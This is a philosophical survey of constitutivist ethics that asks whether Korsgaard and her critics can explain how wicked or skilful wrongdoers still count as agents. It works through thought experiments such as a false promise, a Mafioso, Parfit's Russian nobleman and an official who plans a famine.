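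Lindeman suggests that constitutivists look at a thing's history instead. She takes the idea from Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology, who noticed that some diseased hearts can't pump blood and that some water pumps can. On Millikan's view, something is a heart because of its "proper function", which depends on its history and not on what it can do. Lindeman extends this to houses, whose builders choose their form because it gives shelter, and to spouses, who are spouses because of a past wedding or something like it. A thing's history determines which standards apply to it but doesn't ensure that it meets any of them. On this view, the Very Bad House is still a house, because the wind doesn't change what its builders made it for.

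Lindeman only sketches this proposal and doesn't say what sort of history would make a movement an action. Bachman (2018) takes a similar idea a little further in a doctoral dissertation, *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*. Bachman once owned a toaster that burned the bread on every setting. Korsgaard identifies a thing by how its organisation enables it to do what it does, which would make this machine a bread burner in good working order. To call it a malfunctioning toaster, we have to classify it by what it is *for*. Bachman thinks that a movement is likewise an action if the person's intentions connect it in the right way to her capacity for action, whose function is to get things done. If she acts on a principle that serves this function badly, she has still acted.

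The woman's false promise could then be fully an action, but it is not clear that it would be defective. If human beings evolved the ability to act because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, lying must sometimes have helped too. If the function of an action comes from the agent's own intentions, the promise did what the woman intended it to do. Bachman follows Korsgaard in adding self-constitution to the function of action, but this helps only if immoral people constitute themselves badly, the claim that created the problem. Lindeman's proposal explains how an action could fall short of a standard, but not whether any of the standards for action are moral.

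The standards may also be hard to discover. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, challenges constitutivists who ground standards of excellence and defect for agents in the nature of agency. She argues that common negative assumptions about disability distort our view of the capacities for agency, so we may overlook the possibility that some disabled ways of acting are compatible with excellence. A constitutivist who appeals to proper functions should take this seriously, since she too must say what a capacity is for before she can call anything a defect in it.

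Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, suggests another way to do without a minimum standard. Philosophers have claimed, for instance, that people always act "under the guise of the good", meaning that they see something good in what they do, and critics have offered apparent counterexamples. Fix interprets such claims in terms of the nature of the capacity to act, which allows for the counterexamples and explains why they seem odd. An odd action could then be an action because of the capacity the person exercised, even if it barely resembled a typical action.

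### Spouses and life partners

In *Threshold Constitutivism and Social Kinds*, Coleman (2023) defends the threshold commitment against the example of spouses. She does not think constitutivists need to explain norms in general, but she still wants to show that the example is not a problem for constitutivism.

She argues that Lindeman has confused two kinds. A spouse is someone with a certain legal status, which has no standards of its own. A life partner is someone who keeps up at least some of a set of relationships with another person over a long time, such as sharing a home, money, affection or sex. Life partners can be good or bad at this, and those who are bad enough stop being life partners. People usually marry someone they think will be a good life partner, and no-fault divorce lets them leave if they change their minds. This makes it easy to think, mistakenly, that the standards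 for life partners apply to spouses.

But suppose a man deserts his wife and stays away for ten years without divorcing her. According to Coleman, he isn't a bad spouse, because there are no standards for being a spouse, and he isn't a bad life partner, because he is no longer one. His wife will say that he is a terrible husband. Coleman could reply that she means he should have remained her life partner, as he promised. That is plausible, but it makes the standard depend on a past event, much as Lindeman proposes.

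Coleman has a second defence, in case some kinds have standards but no minimum. She separates *what* a kind's standards are from *why* anyone should comply with them. Threshold constitutivists can answer the first question as other constitutivists do, by looking at the nature of the kind. A good doctor, for example, helps her patients become and remain healthy. They appeal to a minimum only to answer the second question.

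Suppose anyone could buy a medical licence, as people buy fishing licences, and keep it however useless she was. Then we couldn't tell a bad doctor that she would stop being a doctor unless she helped her patients. Coleman responds that we ought to change the rules so that this would be true. Other kinds are bad, and nobody should comply with their standards. For example, Coleman imagines a licence for "gratuitous tormentors", whose standard is to cause as much pointless pain as possible. If a tormentor asks why she should meet this standard, a threshold constitutivist can correctly answer that she shouldn't.

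The distinction between the two questions shows that threshold constitutivists don't need a minimum standard for spouses to say what a good spouse would be like, a point Lindeman would welcome. They need a minimum only to explain why anyone should comply, and here the reply is much weaker. The fact that we should reform the licensing rules does not explain why a doctor who already has a licence should help the patient in front of her.

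Coleman's full answer is that a person should be a doctor, or a society should have doctors, if this is necessary for acting well as an intentional agent. This answer therefore depends on the standards for intentional agents, and no legislature can change what it takes to be an intentional agent. If there is a minimum standard for being one, that standard faces Lindeman's third objection. If there is none, we can't tell someone who acts badly that she risks not being an agent. Coleman says that constitutivists have to address the question "why be an intentional agent?", but does not try to answer it.

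### Breaking a rule and rejecting it

Coleman also points out that many kinds connected with action are social, and that people decide together what it takes to belong to them. Pauer-Studer treats morality as a social practice, so she can say that the categorical imperative is constitutive of that practice and that people can act without taking part in it.

Pauer-Studer relies on a distinction that John Searle and John Rawls used, between constitutive rules, which define a practice, and regulative rules, which tell participants what to do. The same rule can do both, as the rule for moving pawns helps to define chess and also guides the players. Ferrero thinks that a player who makes an illegal move has stopped playing chess. Pauer-Studer is more lenient, and holds that a player can break the rules now and then but can't reject them and remain a player. If I move a pawn sideways by mistake,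 my opponent corrects me and we carry on. If I keep doing it, she will eventually conclude that I have given up playing with her. Similarly, a basketball player who breaks a rule is still playing basketball, but the referee will send him off if he disregards the rules altogether.

Kant gave several formulas of the categorical imperative. The two best known are the one about universal laws and the one that tells us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. Pauer-Studer thinks a less familiar formula is fundamental. It tells us to act as members of a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who live under common laws and respect one another as ends. She argues that this formula combines everything indispensable to morality, namely universality, equal respect and laws that everyone affected could accept.

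The other formulas then provide tests for particular maxims. We can ask whether everyone could act on a maxim without contradiction, and whether we could rationally want to live in a world where they did. We can also ask whether the other person could agree to how we propose to treat her if she knew our maxim. The woman's false promise fails this last test, since the lender would not hand over the money if he knew her plan.

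Pauer-Studer would say that the woman has broken a regulative rule. If she still accepts, in principle, that she has to act on maxims other people could accept, she is still a moral agent. A person who rejects such tests altogether, and lives by a principle that conflicts with the realm of ends, may lose his identity as a *moral* agent, but he remains an agent because the categorical imperative is not constitutive of agency as such. Korsgaard's moral law is nearly the same as the formula of the realm of ends, but she tries to derive it from the will of the individual agent, which Pauer-Studer thinks is inconsistent with her account of wrongdoing.

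This deals well with the false promise. The woman acted fully, she violated a standard she accepts, and the lender can resent her as one participant in the practice who has wronged another. The swindler is harder to place. After ten years of fraud he looks like the player who keeps moving his pawns sideways, but he also resembles a player who moves the pieces while his opponent isn't looking. He needs other people to keep the rules and to believe that he keeps them too, and he would probably be indignant if somebody swindled him. He is still a participant if that means someone who makes claims on others under the rules, but not if it means someone who sincerely accepts them. The comparison with games does not settle which definition to use.

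### Someone who never joined

If morality is a practice, a person who stays out of it is not bound by its rules merely because he acts. Korsgaard's theory was attractive partly because nobody could escape the standards of action, and Pauer-Studer gives this up in the case of morality. She argues that we can't show that a commitment to morality is inevitable and shouldn't try to, because the gap between being an agent and being a moral agent makes the gravest kind of bad action possible.

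Pauer-Studer still thinks that everyone has good reason to join the practice of morality. Our actions affect one another, so we need common rules to live together on terms of respect. Without such rules, I would be at the mercy of other people's arbitrary wills, and they could use me as a tool. I therefore have a reason to endorse principles that oblige them to treat me as an agent. She says that this reason is more than instrumental, and that no one could reject it from any reasonable practical point of view.

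Pauer-Studer contrasts her view with Korsgaard's answer to G. A. Cohen. Cohen had described an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who reflects on his impulses as much as anyone does. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations under the code are real, but that he would give the code up if he reflected on the value of his own humanity. Whether he reflects that far, Korsgaard said, depends on "how much of the light of reflection is on". Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of moral principles can't depend on how much a Mafioso reflects. On her account, he may reject the principles, but they are still valid and he has reason to accept them.

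It is hard to explain what this reason is. The Mafioso has a reason to want other people to respect him, but he needs a further reason to respect *them*, and he may get what he wants by being feared. Pauer-Studer addresses her argument to socially vulnerable agents, so it would presumably have less force for a tyrant or a machine with little to fear from anyone.

Pauer-Studer could answer that the Mafioso's point of view is not reasonable. But if being reasonable includes caring about what others could accept, the Mafioso will reply that he doesn't care about this. If it doesn't include this, and he has the reason simply because he can think about what to do, then practical reason itself supports morality, whether or not anyone belongs to a practice. Her distinction between rules therefore explains how moral agents can act badly, but her answer to the Mafioso depends on a separate claim about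 reasons.

### Acting together

Bachman also gives morality a social basis, but he looks for it in something that people do all the time. He thinks that a constitutive principle binds a person when she commits herself to the activity it governs. The activity he has in mind is shared agency, in which people do something together, such as singing a duet or building a shed. He argues that the moral law, by which he means Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, is constitutive of shared agency:

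1. People who act together are answerable to one another for doing their parts.
2. They become answerable by committing themselves, and nobody can make this commitment for somebody else.
3. A person whom someone has forced or tricked into joining in has not committed herself to acting together with him.
4. So anyone who treats another person merely as a means is not sharing agency with her.

Bachman takes the first step from Margaret Gilbert and defends it against Michael Bratman. Bratman imagines that I threaten to blow up your house unless you sing a duet with me. He thinks we could share an intention to sing even though you owe me nothing, so people can act together without being answerable to each other. Gilbert is committed to saying that if we do share the intention, you owe me your part, though not as a moral duty. Bachman thinks both are wrong because we don't share an intention.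 You intend to save your house, and you would be glad if I died before we finished the duet.

Bratman also imagines two singers who plan a duet but agree that either may back out at will and that neither is obliged to continue. Bachman replies that someone who denies having any reason to take the means to an end has not really set himself that end. Likewise, two people who say "let's build a shed, but neither of us is committed to doing anything" have not really decided to build a shed together.

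This account easily explains bad action. When I threaten you, I act, but alone. The problem returns, however, for *shared* action. If people have to comply with the moral law to act together, nobody can wrong a partner in this way while acting with her. Yet two people might run a shop together for years while one secretly takes money from the till. It seems natural to say that he wrongs her as her partner, in the business they run together. Bachman could say that they share only part of what they do, but this is close to Korsgaard's claim that bad actions are only partly actions. He might do better to borrow Pauer-Studer's distinction and say that the thief has broken a rule of the partnership without rejecting it.

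Bachman admits that his view, as it stands, makes morality optional. A person could avoid the moral law by not sharing his agency with anyone. A mafioso could also share his agency with his gang and treat them as ends, while running a racket against everyone else.

Bachman's suggested answer is that people are committed to sociality. Most of what we care about, including work, art, sport, friendship and family, involves acting with others, and few of us could give it all up. But this commits us only to sharing our agency with *some* people, and the mafioso already does that. One could add that we never know whose help we might need, so we should treat everyone as a possible partner. Bachman doubts that everyone is a possible partner, and he thinks this argument gives the wrong kind of reason, because I would be treating you well for the sake of my own success. He prefers to start from a commitment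 to living with others, which includes being open to acting with anyone who is willing to act with us. He presents this as a direction for further work and does not claim to have shown that everyone has the commitment.

Kenneth Walden, whose work Bachman discusses, looks for a social commitment that comes with every intention. Walden argues that other people must in principle be able to interpret what we intend. He concludes that we have to recognise their authority to ask that our actions make sense, much as baseball players have to recognise the umpire's authority. From there he hopes to show that we must take other people's claims seriously in general. Bachman objects that an interpreter's opinion doesn't settle what I intend in the way that an umpire's decision settles whether a runner is out. The mafioso would have little trouble meeting the requirement anyway, because his threats work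 only if people understand them.

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, gives a reason to expect that any constitutivist account of morality will have this trouble. She argues that constitutive norms are characteristically escapable in a way she calls jurisdictional, and that constitutivism therefore fits the norms for belief better than it fits moral norms. If she is right, a constitutivist may have to choose between saying that moral norms are constitutive and saying that nobody can escape them. Pauer-Studer can accept that choice, since she has already given up the claim that commitment to morality is inescapable. Bachman still hopes to find a commitment to other people that nobody can give up.

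## Whether agency and morality require the same unity

Pauer-Studer and Bachman include other people in their accounts from the start, as members of a practice or as partners. Korsgaard instead tries to derive morality from the agential unity that a single person needs in order to act. To do this and also explain bad action, she needs one kind of unity that every action requires, that bad actions have less of, and that only the moral law fully supplies. Garnett argues that she uses "unity" for two different things and has not shown that either fits this description.

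### Having a constitution and having a good one

If Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing succeeds, it shows that an agent needs some principle for choosing among her desires. Garnett calls the unity that any such principle brings "procedural unity". A person has it when one part of her can speak for the whole, as a foreign minister speaks for a country. Procedural unity seems to be all or nothing, because a group of people either shares a constitution or doesn't.

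Procedural unity may come in degrees after all. A constitution can be in force in the capital and ignored in the provinces, and a person can follow her principle on most days but not when she is tired. But these degrees would rank people by how reliably they follow their own principles, whatever those are. The man who makes health his end but stays on the sofa would rank low, while a swindler who never wavers would rank near the top.

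Garnett says that when Korsgaard turns to bad action, she asks how good a soul's constitution is, no longer whether it has one. She reasons that a constitution's purpose is to unify the soul, so a defective one must leave the soul less unified. Souls can therefore be more or less unified, but this unity must be more substantive than procedural unity, which any constitution supplies. Korsgaard may think that procedural unity is the lowest degree of the same unity. Garnett doubts this, but he thinks she needs a new argument either way, because the argument against particularistic willing does not show that action requires substantive unity.

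He illustrates the danger with two deliberately bad arguments. The first concerns the architect Frank Gehry's house in Santa Monica, which he designed so that its parts would seem not to belong together. Houses need unity, since a pile of bricks is not a house, so Gehry's house must be defective. The second concerns republican constitutions, which divide power among separate institutions. Constitutions need unity too, so republican constitutions must be defective. In both arguments "unity" changes its meaning halfway through. Gehry's house still has the unity that distinguishes a house from a pile of bricks, even though its parts seem not to belong together. If someone argues that wicked people are defective agents because agents need unity and wicked people lack it, we have to check that "unity" means the same thing throughout.

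Korsgaard discusses the separation of powers in a passage of *Self-Constitution* on Kant's political philosophy. She imagines a hundred people who want to form a state. Ninety-eight want majority rule and two want an autocracy with Solomon in charge. They can't settle this by voting, because they disagree about whether votes should settle things, so whichever side prevails will tyrannise the other. Kant's solution is a republic with separate powers, in which officials act only as delegates and nobody's rights depend on anybody's will, not even the majority's. She concludes that a people or a soul has true unity only under such a constitution, and that the unity is merely apparent when one part rules another. She could therefore say that the separation of powers is compatible with the kind of unity that matters, which a tyrant's single-mindedness does not provide.

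This gives a fairly clear idea of what the just soul has and the tyrannical soul lacks. But Kant's argument is about who has the right to rule, and Korsgaard allows in the same passage that people under a ruler without legitimate authority can still function as a collective agent. Solomon's subjects could build a harbour or fight a war. If a despotic state can act, she needs a further reason to think it acts *less* than a republic does, and the same goes for a despotic soul.

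Garnett suggests that substantive unity might be a good thing for an agent to have without being a constitutive standard of agency. Most of us would rather be agile than clumsy, but nobody thinks a clumsy person's actions are less than fully actions.

### Following a principle whatever happens

Korsgaard's examples ought to show what substantive unity is, but Garnett cannot find a single thing that fits them all. It can't be faithfulness to a principle, because Jeremy, the student who wastes his evening, is faithful to his. His maxim was to study in order to satisfy his strongest current inclination, and he doesn't abandon it when he goes for a walk. It can't be commitment to particular ends, because the tyrant is the most committed to his, while the just person would reconsider even a promise if keeping it meant the end of the world. And it can't be success, because a just person could also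 have an evening as wasted as Jeremy's.

Korsgaard's best answer is that only the just person can follow her principles whatever happens, because those principles are universal. People with the other constitutions, she says, lose their unity on certain occasions. Garnett replies that the other constitutions' principles are universal too. Whatever happens, someone can go on trying to do the honourable or the prudent thing. Circumstances may prevent them from succeeding, but the same is true of the just person.

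Garnett may conclude this too quickly, because a principle can leave a choice unsettled. Suppose a commander must either surrender or break his word to an ally, and his code of honour condemns both equally. If he has no other principle, he will act on his stronger impulse, and his action will come from that impulse rather than from him as a whole. We could then rank principles by how many situations they cover, and this ranking would have a real connection with the argument against particularistic willing.

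The moral law would not come first, which is a problem for Korsgaard. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, observes that neither of Korsgaard's two imperatives determines how a person should fit her ends together. The hypothetical imperative only requires her to take the means to her ends, and the categorical imperative rules out some maxims without settling which of the rest to adopt. Korsgaard herself speaks of a "missing principle" here. If a just woman could devote her life to either medicine or music, these imperatives would not settle which she should choose, whereas the principle of doing whatever brings the most power would settle almost every such choice. So if covering more cases makes a person more unified, the tyrant may be more unified than the just woman.

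### The Russian nobleman

Korsgaard also connects unity with morality through a distinction between private and public reasons. Suppose you and I want the same object, and I think this gives me a reason to shoot you. If I universalise, I have to admit that you have a reason to shoot me. I can admit it and try to shoot first, because my reason is private. It has force only for me, even if you have one just like it. Korsgaard compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are much alike, though each of us must have our own. A public reason has force for other people too, so if your reason for staying alive were public, it would count with me when I decided what to do.

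Korsgaard admits that the categorical imperative alone does not rule out the shooting. The moral law does rule it out, because it requires us to treat our reasons as public. She argues that we have to do this anyway to remain single agents over time. Her main example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young Russian nobleman is a socialist and will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age and to want to keep it. So he signs a contract that will give the land away when he inherits. Only his wife can revoke the contract, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to.

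Korsgaard says that this man's soul is in a state of civil war, and "that is why he fails as an agent". He expects his values to change but doesn't expect to become irrational, and he treats the reasons he will have in later life as obstacles rather than as reasons. His younger self is trying to defeat his older self, just as I tried to shoot you first.

Garnett asks what a properly unified person would be like. Her values might never change as drastically as the nobleman's, but no principle can guarantee that. Even a supremely virtuous woman might learn that she will lose her ability to respond to some important moral reasons. She might then have a duty to limit the damage by restricting her future choices, and she would be plotting against her future self just as the nobleman does. On Korsgaard's account, the difference must be that this woman regards the change as a decline, because she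 judges her future self by reasons that will still apply to her.

Garnett then alters the story so that the nobleman can do the same. Socialist ideas have only strengthened the young man's feudal belief that a lord must care for his people. He thinks that every nobleman has a reason to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This reason is private because it doesn't require him to do anything about another lord's serfs. But his older self will still be a nobleman, so the reason will apply to him, and he will act irrationally if he keeps the land. The young man can therefore hold his future self to a standard without treating any reason as public.

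Korsgaard could reply that the young man shares a reason with his older self, since he signs a contract to make sure that his older self does what he ought to do. If the reason were entirely private, he would see his older self's failures as he sees those of the lord of the next estate, which he can deplore without doing anything about them. This supports her view that shared reasons hold a person together over time. But he shares the reason only within his own life. The serfs on the next estate gain nothing from it, and the moral law requires reasons that everyone can share.

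### From a later self to everyone else

The argument about unity over time is more plausible if we leave other people out of it. Parfit thought that no deep fact makes a person the same as whoever will have her body in the future. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, answers that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent as herself. To train as a doctor, for example, she has to continue tomorrow what she began today, and she will not do that if today's reasons no longer matter to her. So anyone with a plan that takes time has to share reasons with at least her future self.

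Korsgaard tries to extend this to everybody. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs her argument in four steps:

1. Nobody can interact with other people without respecting their humanity.
2. Everybody has to interact with at least one person, namely herself.
3. She cannot coherently decide to interact only with certain selves, because selves come into existence through action.
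4. So she has to respect humanity in everybody.

"Interacting," in the strong sense used here, means deliberating together about a joint action, as a teacher and a student do when they agree on a time to meet. Each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on the decision, so interaction in this sense plausibly requires respect. The third step is the controversial one. Korsgaard thinks I can't decide in advance to respect only my own reasons, because which reasons are mine depends partly on what I choose. Walden compares such a decision to intending to go two feet to the left of wherever I end up going.

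Walden objects that people make decisions of this kind all the time. He imagines homesteaders on the prairie who have no property lines and have only just begun to build their houses. When a neighbour suggests that they work on both houses together, or build a duplex, a settler can say that he would rather work on his own house. He hardly has a house yet, but he knows which one is his. Similarly, a person whose self is still in progress can decide not to join forces with a man called Felix.

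The argument also resembles the sorites paradox. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everybody is bald. Similarly, there may be no sharp boundary between the people whose reasons I share and the people whose reasons I don't, but Felix may still clearly be someone whose reasons I don't share.

These objections are hard to answer, and even writers who sympathise with Korsgaard regard this part of her theory as unfinished. Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, defends the account of agency that Korsgaard's ethics needs, but thinks the most problematic step in her argument is the one from valuing one's own choices to valuing everyone's. Fyfe suspects that the fate of Kantian ethics depends on this step. Without it we would have something like Sartre's existentialism, which commits each of us to valuing only our own free choices. In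 Fyfe's example, Mike, a well-paid IT worker, pretends to be a fireman to get a free haircut from a barber who is nearly bankrupt. Mike values his own choices, and Korsgaard has to explain why this commits him to valuing the barber's.

Pauer-Studer thinks that calling reasons "public" does not supply the explanation. Mike's reason is already public in one sense, since the barber would understand him if he said he wanted to save money. Morality needs reasons that the barber could also accept. Pauer-Studer argues that Korsgaard can't get these from the individual will, because a law I make for myself doesn't automatically give anyone else a reason.

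### A free will that chooses another law

Pauer-Studer also argues that Korsgaard's defence of morality conflicts with her account of bad action. The defence follows Kant's argument that a free will must act on a law that it gives itself. A law must be universal, and the categorical imperative demands exactly this, so it is the law of a free will. Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same". But to explain bad action, Korsgaard says that people can give themselves the wrong law, such as honour or prudence. If a free will can choose among several laws, its freedom does not commit it to morality, but if it has only one law, nobody can freely choose a wrong one.

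Korsgaard can reply by separating the categorical imperative from the moral law. As she uses the terms, the argument from freedom establishes only the categorical imperative. The man who lives by honour satisfies that imperative, so he is free even though he breaks the moral law. As Pauer-Studer notes, Korsgaard conceded in *The Sources of Normativity* that her argument had not yet shown the moral law to be the law of a free will.

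This reply removes the contradiction, but it means Korsgaard can't equate a free will with a moral one until she has shown that free agents must treat their reasons as public. If that argument fails, she will have explained how people can freely choose a bad principle, but not why their freedom commits them to a better one.

### A unified consequentialist

Even if the argument about public reasons works, it may not rule out consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by how much good they bring about. Cummiskey accepts Korsgaard's whole account of agency for the sake of argument and asks why a unified agent could not be a consequentialist. Such an agent might make a false promise to get a loan if the money would save several lives, which Kant would not allow.

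Her principle is fully universal. It would not be self-defeating if everyone adopted it, since that would presumably bring about even more good. The publicity of reasons doesn't obviously exclude it either. Korsgaard says that public reasons are roughly what other philosophers call agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for everyone, and consequentialists accept such reasons.

Korsgaard objects that maximising the overall good is a substantive aim, and that the basic principles of willing must be formal. Cummiskey replies that a consequentialist need not assume this aim at the outset, because it could emerge from correct deliberation. Kant thought that reason requires us to make other people's happiness one of our ends. If he was right, Kantians have to argue that we should promote it only within the limits of other duties, rather than as much as possible.

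Korsgaard also objects that utility cannot be the principle that unifies a utilitarian. A utilitarian wants to maximise happiness or satisfaction, so she values the truth only when it is useful. But she can't apply this policy to herself without telling herself the truth about when the truth is useful. Korsgaard infers that truth must come before utility in a person's own thinking. Cummiskey answers that a person may need the truth to decide what to do even if truthfulness is not what makes actions right. Kantians are in the same position, since they need the truth about whether a maxim can be universal.

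He also mentions Jill Price, a woman with an extraordinary memory for her own past. She has written that other people make their lives into a story by forgetting most of what happens to them, and that she has not been able to. If a coherent self depends on selective forgetting, then unifying oneself may sometimes mean knowing less of the truth.

Cummiskey asks which moral theory follows from Korsgaard's account, not whether wicked people are unified, but his question also matters for the problem of bad action. A Kantian and a consequentialist will sometimes disagree about whether to make a false promise, and they can't both be right. If both can be fully unified, at least one of them will sometimes act wrongly without being any less unified, and Korsgaard will need another explanation of what makes the action defective.

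### The missing argument

Garnett says Korsgaard has to show both that some principles unify a person more than others, with the moral law unifying her most, and that unity in *that same sense* is a constitutive standard of action. Korsgaard already accepts that some kinds of disunity leave agency intact. The virtuous woman who foresees her own decline is divided over time, but she still acts when she restricts her own later choices. Korsgaard would therefore have to explain why the disunity of bad people is different.

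A successful argument would probably have to start from something every action requires, such as the link between deciding to do something and doing it. It would show that immoral principles weaken this link even in people whose luck holds, and that respect for everyone's reasons strengthens it. The idea that a person has to share reasons with her later self is a good starting point, because most actions take time. But the swindler also shares reasons with his later self, since he could not otherwise have kept his fraud going for ten years.

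It also isn't enough to claim that long projects require a person to treat everyone's reasons as public. If they required this fully, the swindler would already be doing it, and he plainly isn't. If they required it only to a small degree, he might already meet the requirement, since he has to consider what his victims want in order to deceive them. Korsgaard would then have to show that respecting his victims more would make what he does more fully his own action, and not merely a better one. A clear case of someone who acts wickedly but lacks nothing that action requires would refute her on this point.

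## Skilful wrongdoers and their responsibility

A provincial official spends three years working to get rid of a minority of forty thousand people who live in two mountain valleys. Under cover of a vaccination campaign, his staff list every household. He moves the grain stores down to the plain, one district at a time, and transfers two stationmasters who might object. He tries the plan out on a single village, and when the villagers escape over a pass he had thought closed, he has the pass surveyed and waits another year. Then, in a hard winter, he closes the roads, and most of the people in the valleys starve. He takes no bribes and turns down a promotion that would have moved him away too soon. He sleeps well throughout, and no part of him ever wants to stop.

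A skilful wrongdoer seems to act wickedly while lacking nothing that action requires. A constitutivist can look for a hidden defect in what he does, or admit that it is complete as an action and say that the fault lies elsewhere. The choice affects how much we can blame him, because we normally blame people for what they themselves do.

### Evil actions and evil people

Rose-Barry argues that Korsgaard cannot adequately explain either evil actions or evil people. His argument runs as follows:

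1. Korsgaard offers self-constitution as the key to understanding action and agency in general.
2. An account with this ambition fails on its own terms if it cannot adequately explain some morally important phenomenon.
3. Evil actions and evil people are such a phenomenon, and her account cannot adequately explain them.
4. So her account fails on its own terms.

He concludes that even if self-constitution is the key to agency, we have to give up what Korsgaard takes from Plato and Kant.

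Korsgaard can't easily dismiss the second step as too demanding. One could say that a theory of action need not explain evil, just as a theory of what speech is need not explain why some lies are unforgivable. But Korsgaard wants the standards of morality to *be* standards of action, so if her theory leaves out the worst things people do, it also leaves out much of morality.

The third step needs more support, and Korsgaard's own list of bad constitutions provides some. The official does not live by honour, since he calls off the plan for a year without minding how it looks. If he were merely prudent, he would have taken the promotion. Nor does he act on whatever he happens to want at the moment. That leaves tyranny, which is the constitution an evil person's soul is most likely to have and the one Korsgaard says least about. She admits that she has not yet explained why a person cannot successfully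 unify himself in that way.

Evil actions raise a separate difficulty because people without evil characters can perform them. Suppose a previously decent nurse smothers one patient for an inheritance. On Korsgaard's account, her action is defective to the extent that its principle fails to unify her. Jeremy's wasted evening was defective in the same way, and probably more so, since the nurse at least carried out her plan. Korsgaard could reply that disunity explains only why an action is bad *as an action*, and that what the nurse did to her patient explains why the killing is so much worse than Jeremy's evening. This reply is sensible, but it implies that most of what horrifies us about the killing has nothing to do with how the nurse constituted herself.

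Rose-Barry's alternative also has a drawback. Without the Platonic and Kantian elements, constituting oneself might mean only committing oneself to some principle and living by it, which the official does very well. The theory would then explain how he can act but give us no grounds for objecting to what he does.

### Is the tyrant's unity real?

In her 1999 article on Plato and Kant, Korsgaard grants that the tyrannical soul is unified, but by an obsession rather than by reason, which seeks the good of the whole. Someone defending her might go further and say that the official's unity is false, like the peace of a household kept quiet by fear of the father.

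The idea that a tyrant is weaker than he looks goes back to Plato. In the *Gorgias*, Polus admires tyrants because they can do whatever they like. Socrates replies that tyrants have the least power of anyone. As *Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* explains, Socrates thinks that tyrants confuse skill at getting what they desire with knowledge of what to desire, and that only someone who knows what to want will get what he wants. In another dialogue, he suggests that misery is desiring bad things and getting them.

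This separates two skills, and the official clearly has only the first. Most people would agree that he wants the wrong thing. But Socrates can conclude that he lacks power, or that he acts less than other people, only by assuming that everyone really wants what is good. On that assumption, the official has failed to get what he really wants, though he would say that he succeeded.

The comparison with the quiet household has a similar problem. Some people in such a household would speak if they dared, and the prudent man on Plato's list likewise has luxurious desires that he is holding down. If the official had to suppress his pity every morning, we could say that part of him was ruling the rest by force. But he feels no pity. Korsgaard might suspect that his pity is buried too deeply for him to notice, and she might be right about many human beings. That would be a guess about his psychology,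 however, and her theory is supposed to be an account of what any action requires.

Korsgaard's comparison with a psychotic who has lost his grip on reality does not fit the official well either. The official was wrong about the pass, but he found out and corrected his mistake. He probably knows more about the province's grain, railways and weather than anyone else in it. At most, he has lost his grip on the value of forty thousand lives. That would make his action defective if nobody could fully act without recognising that value, but this is what Korsgaard has to prove. Until she does, the official may have a bad constitution, which Garnett distinguished from having none.

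### Evil as a mistake

Korsgaard also argued, in a 1986 article on Kant, that people always take the ends they choose to be objectively good. This claim makes it natural to say that the official is mistaken about the value of those lives. In *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, Kahn examines what the claim implies for wrongdoing.

Many philosophers think that people see *some* good in whatever they do. On this view, a person can act for what he knows is the weaker reason, as when he watches another episode although he thinks he should go to bed. Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that people take their ends to be objectively good. As Kahn explains it, an objectively good end gives every rational being a reason, and someone who takes her end to be good in this sense takes herself to be fully justified. She need not think she has a duty to pursue it. To read a novel,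 for example, she only has to think that reading it is permissible.

If this is true, nobody acts against duty except by mistake. Kahn argues that even mistaken wrongdoing becomes impossible if we add a thesis of Barbara Herman's that most Kantians accept. Herman points out that a person who helps others out of sympathy may end up helping a thief, so it is partly luck when he does the right thing. She thinks a person who acts from duty does the right thing, and not by accident. Kahn says this can hold without exception only if the motive of duty is in some sense infallible.

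Together, the two theses leave no possible source of evil. It can't come from aiming at something bad, because everyone aims at what they take to be objectively good, or from aiming at the good and missing, because people guided by duty never miss. Since evil plainly exists, Kahn concludes that Kantians must reject at least one of the theses, and he recommends rejecting both.

A Kantian might keep both Herman's thesis and Korsgaard's claim by appealing to self-deception. Kahn notes that Korsgaard usually traces moral error to self-deception, and it is doubtful that a self-deceived person is guided by duty. Suppose the official wanted the valleys empty first and only later persuaded himself that the people in them were dangerous. He represents his end as good, but he has adjusted his idea of duty to fit a plan he already had. Herman's thesis concerns people who are moved by duty, so it would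 not imply that he does the right thing. In that case, Korsgaard's claim still implies that evil is a mistake, but not that it is impossible.

It remains questionable whether all evil is a mistake. Suppose a junior clerk asks the official whether it is wrong to starve people, and he answers "Of course it is" and goes back to his timetable. If Korsgaard's claim is right, he can't mean this the way it sounds.

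Korsgaard could say that the official uses "wrong" to mean what other people condemn, and that he thinks he has good enough reason to ignore them. Kahn allows for something similar when he considers a cultural relativist who says that she often acts against duty and has good reason to do so. The relativist might disagree with Korsgaard only about how to use the word "duty". But even if the official's disagreement with Korsgaard is partly verbal, it is strange to call his fault a mistake. He has heard every argument against the plan and could repeat them accurately, yet he doesn't let them affect what he does.

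Kahn thinks that Kant would have accepted the official's answer as sincere. According to Kant, when we say that a man has no conscience, we mean that he ignores its verdict, not that it gives none. In a note from the mid-1770s, Kant also distinguishes a false moral judgement from an action against the person's own judgement. But he attributes the second to reason's powerlessness over inclination, which is a better explanation of a man losing his temper than of one waiting a year for a survey.

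### What the other answers find wrong with him

Most of the other answers have no difficulty in saying that the official acts. They disagree about whether his action is defective.

Velleman, Katsafanas and Smith would have to judge the official much as they would judge Marta's revenge. The official understands his plan, and he would probably still approve of it if he knew all his motives. Only Smith can find a serious fault, since starving people can't use their rational abilities, but his objection again depends on the step from oneself to others.

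Lindeman's proposal allows standards to apply to the wrongdoer's action even if the action doesn't meet them to any degree, but it leaves open whether any of those standards concern the people in the valleys. Fix could describe the wrongdoer's skill as a perverted form of a capacity, but would have to explain what makes it perverted.

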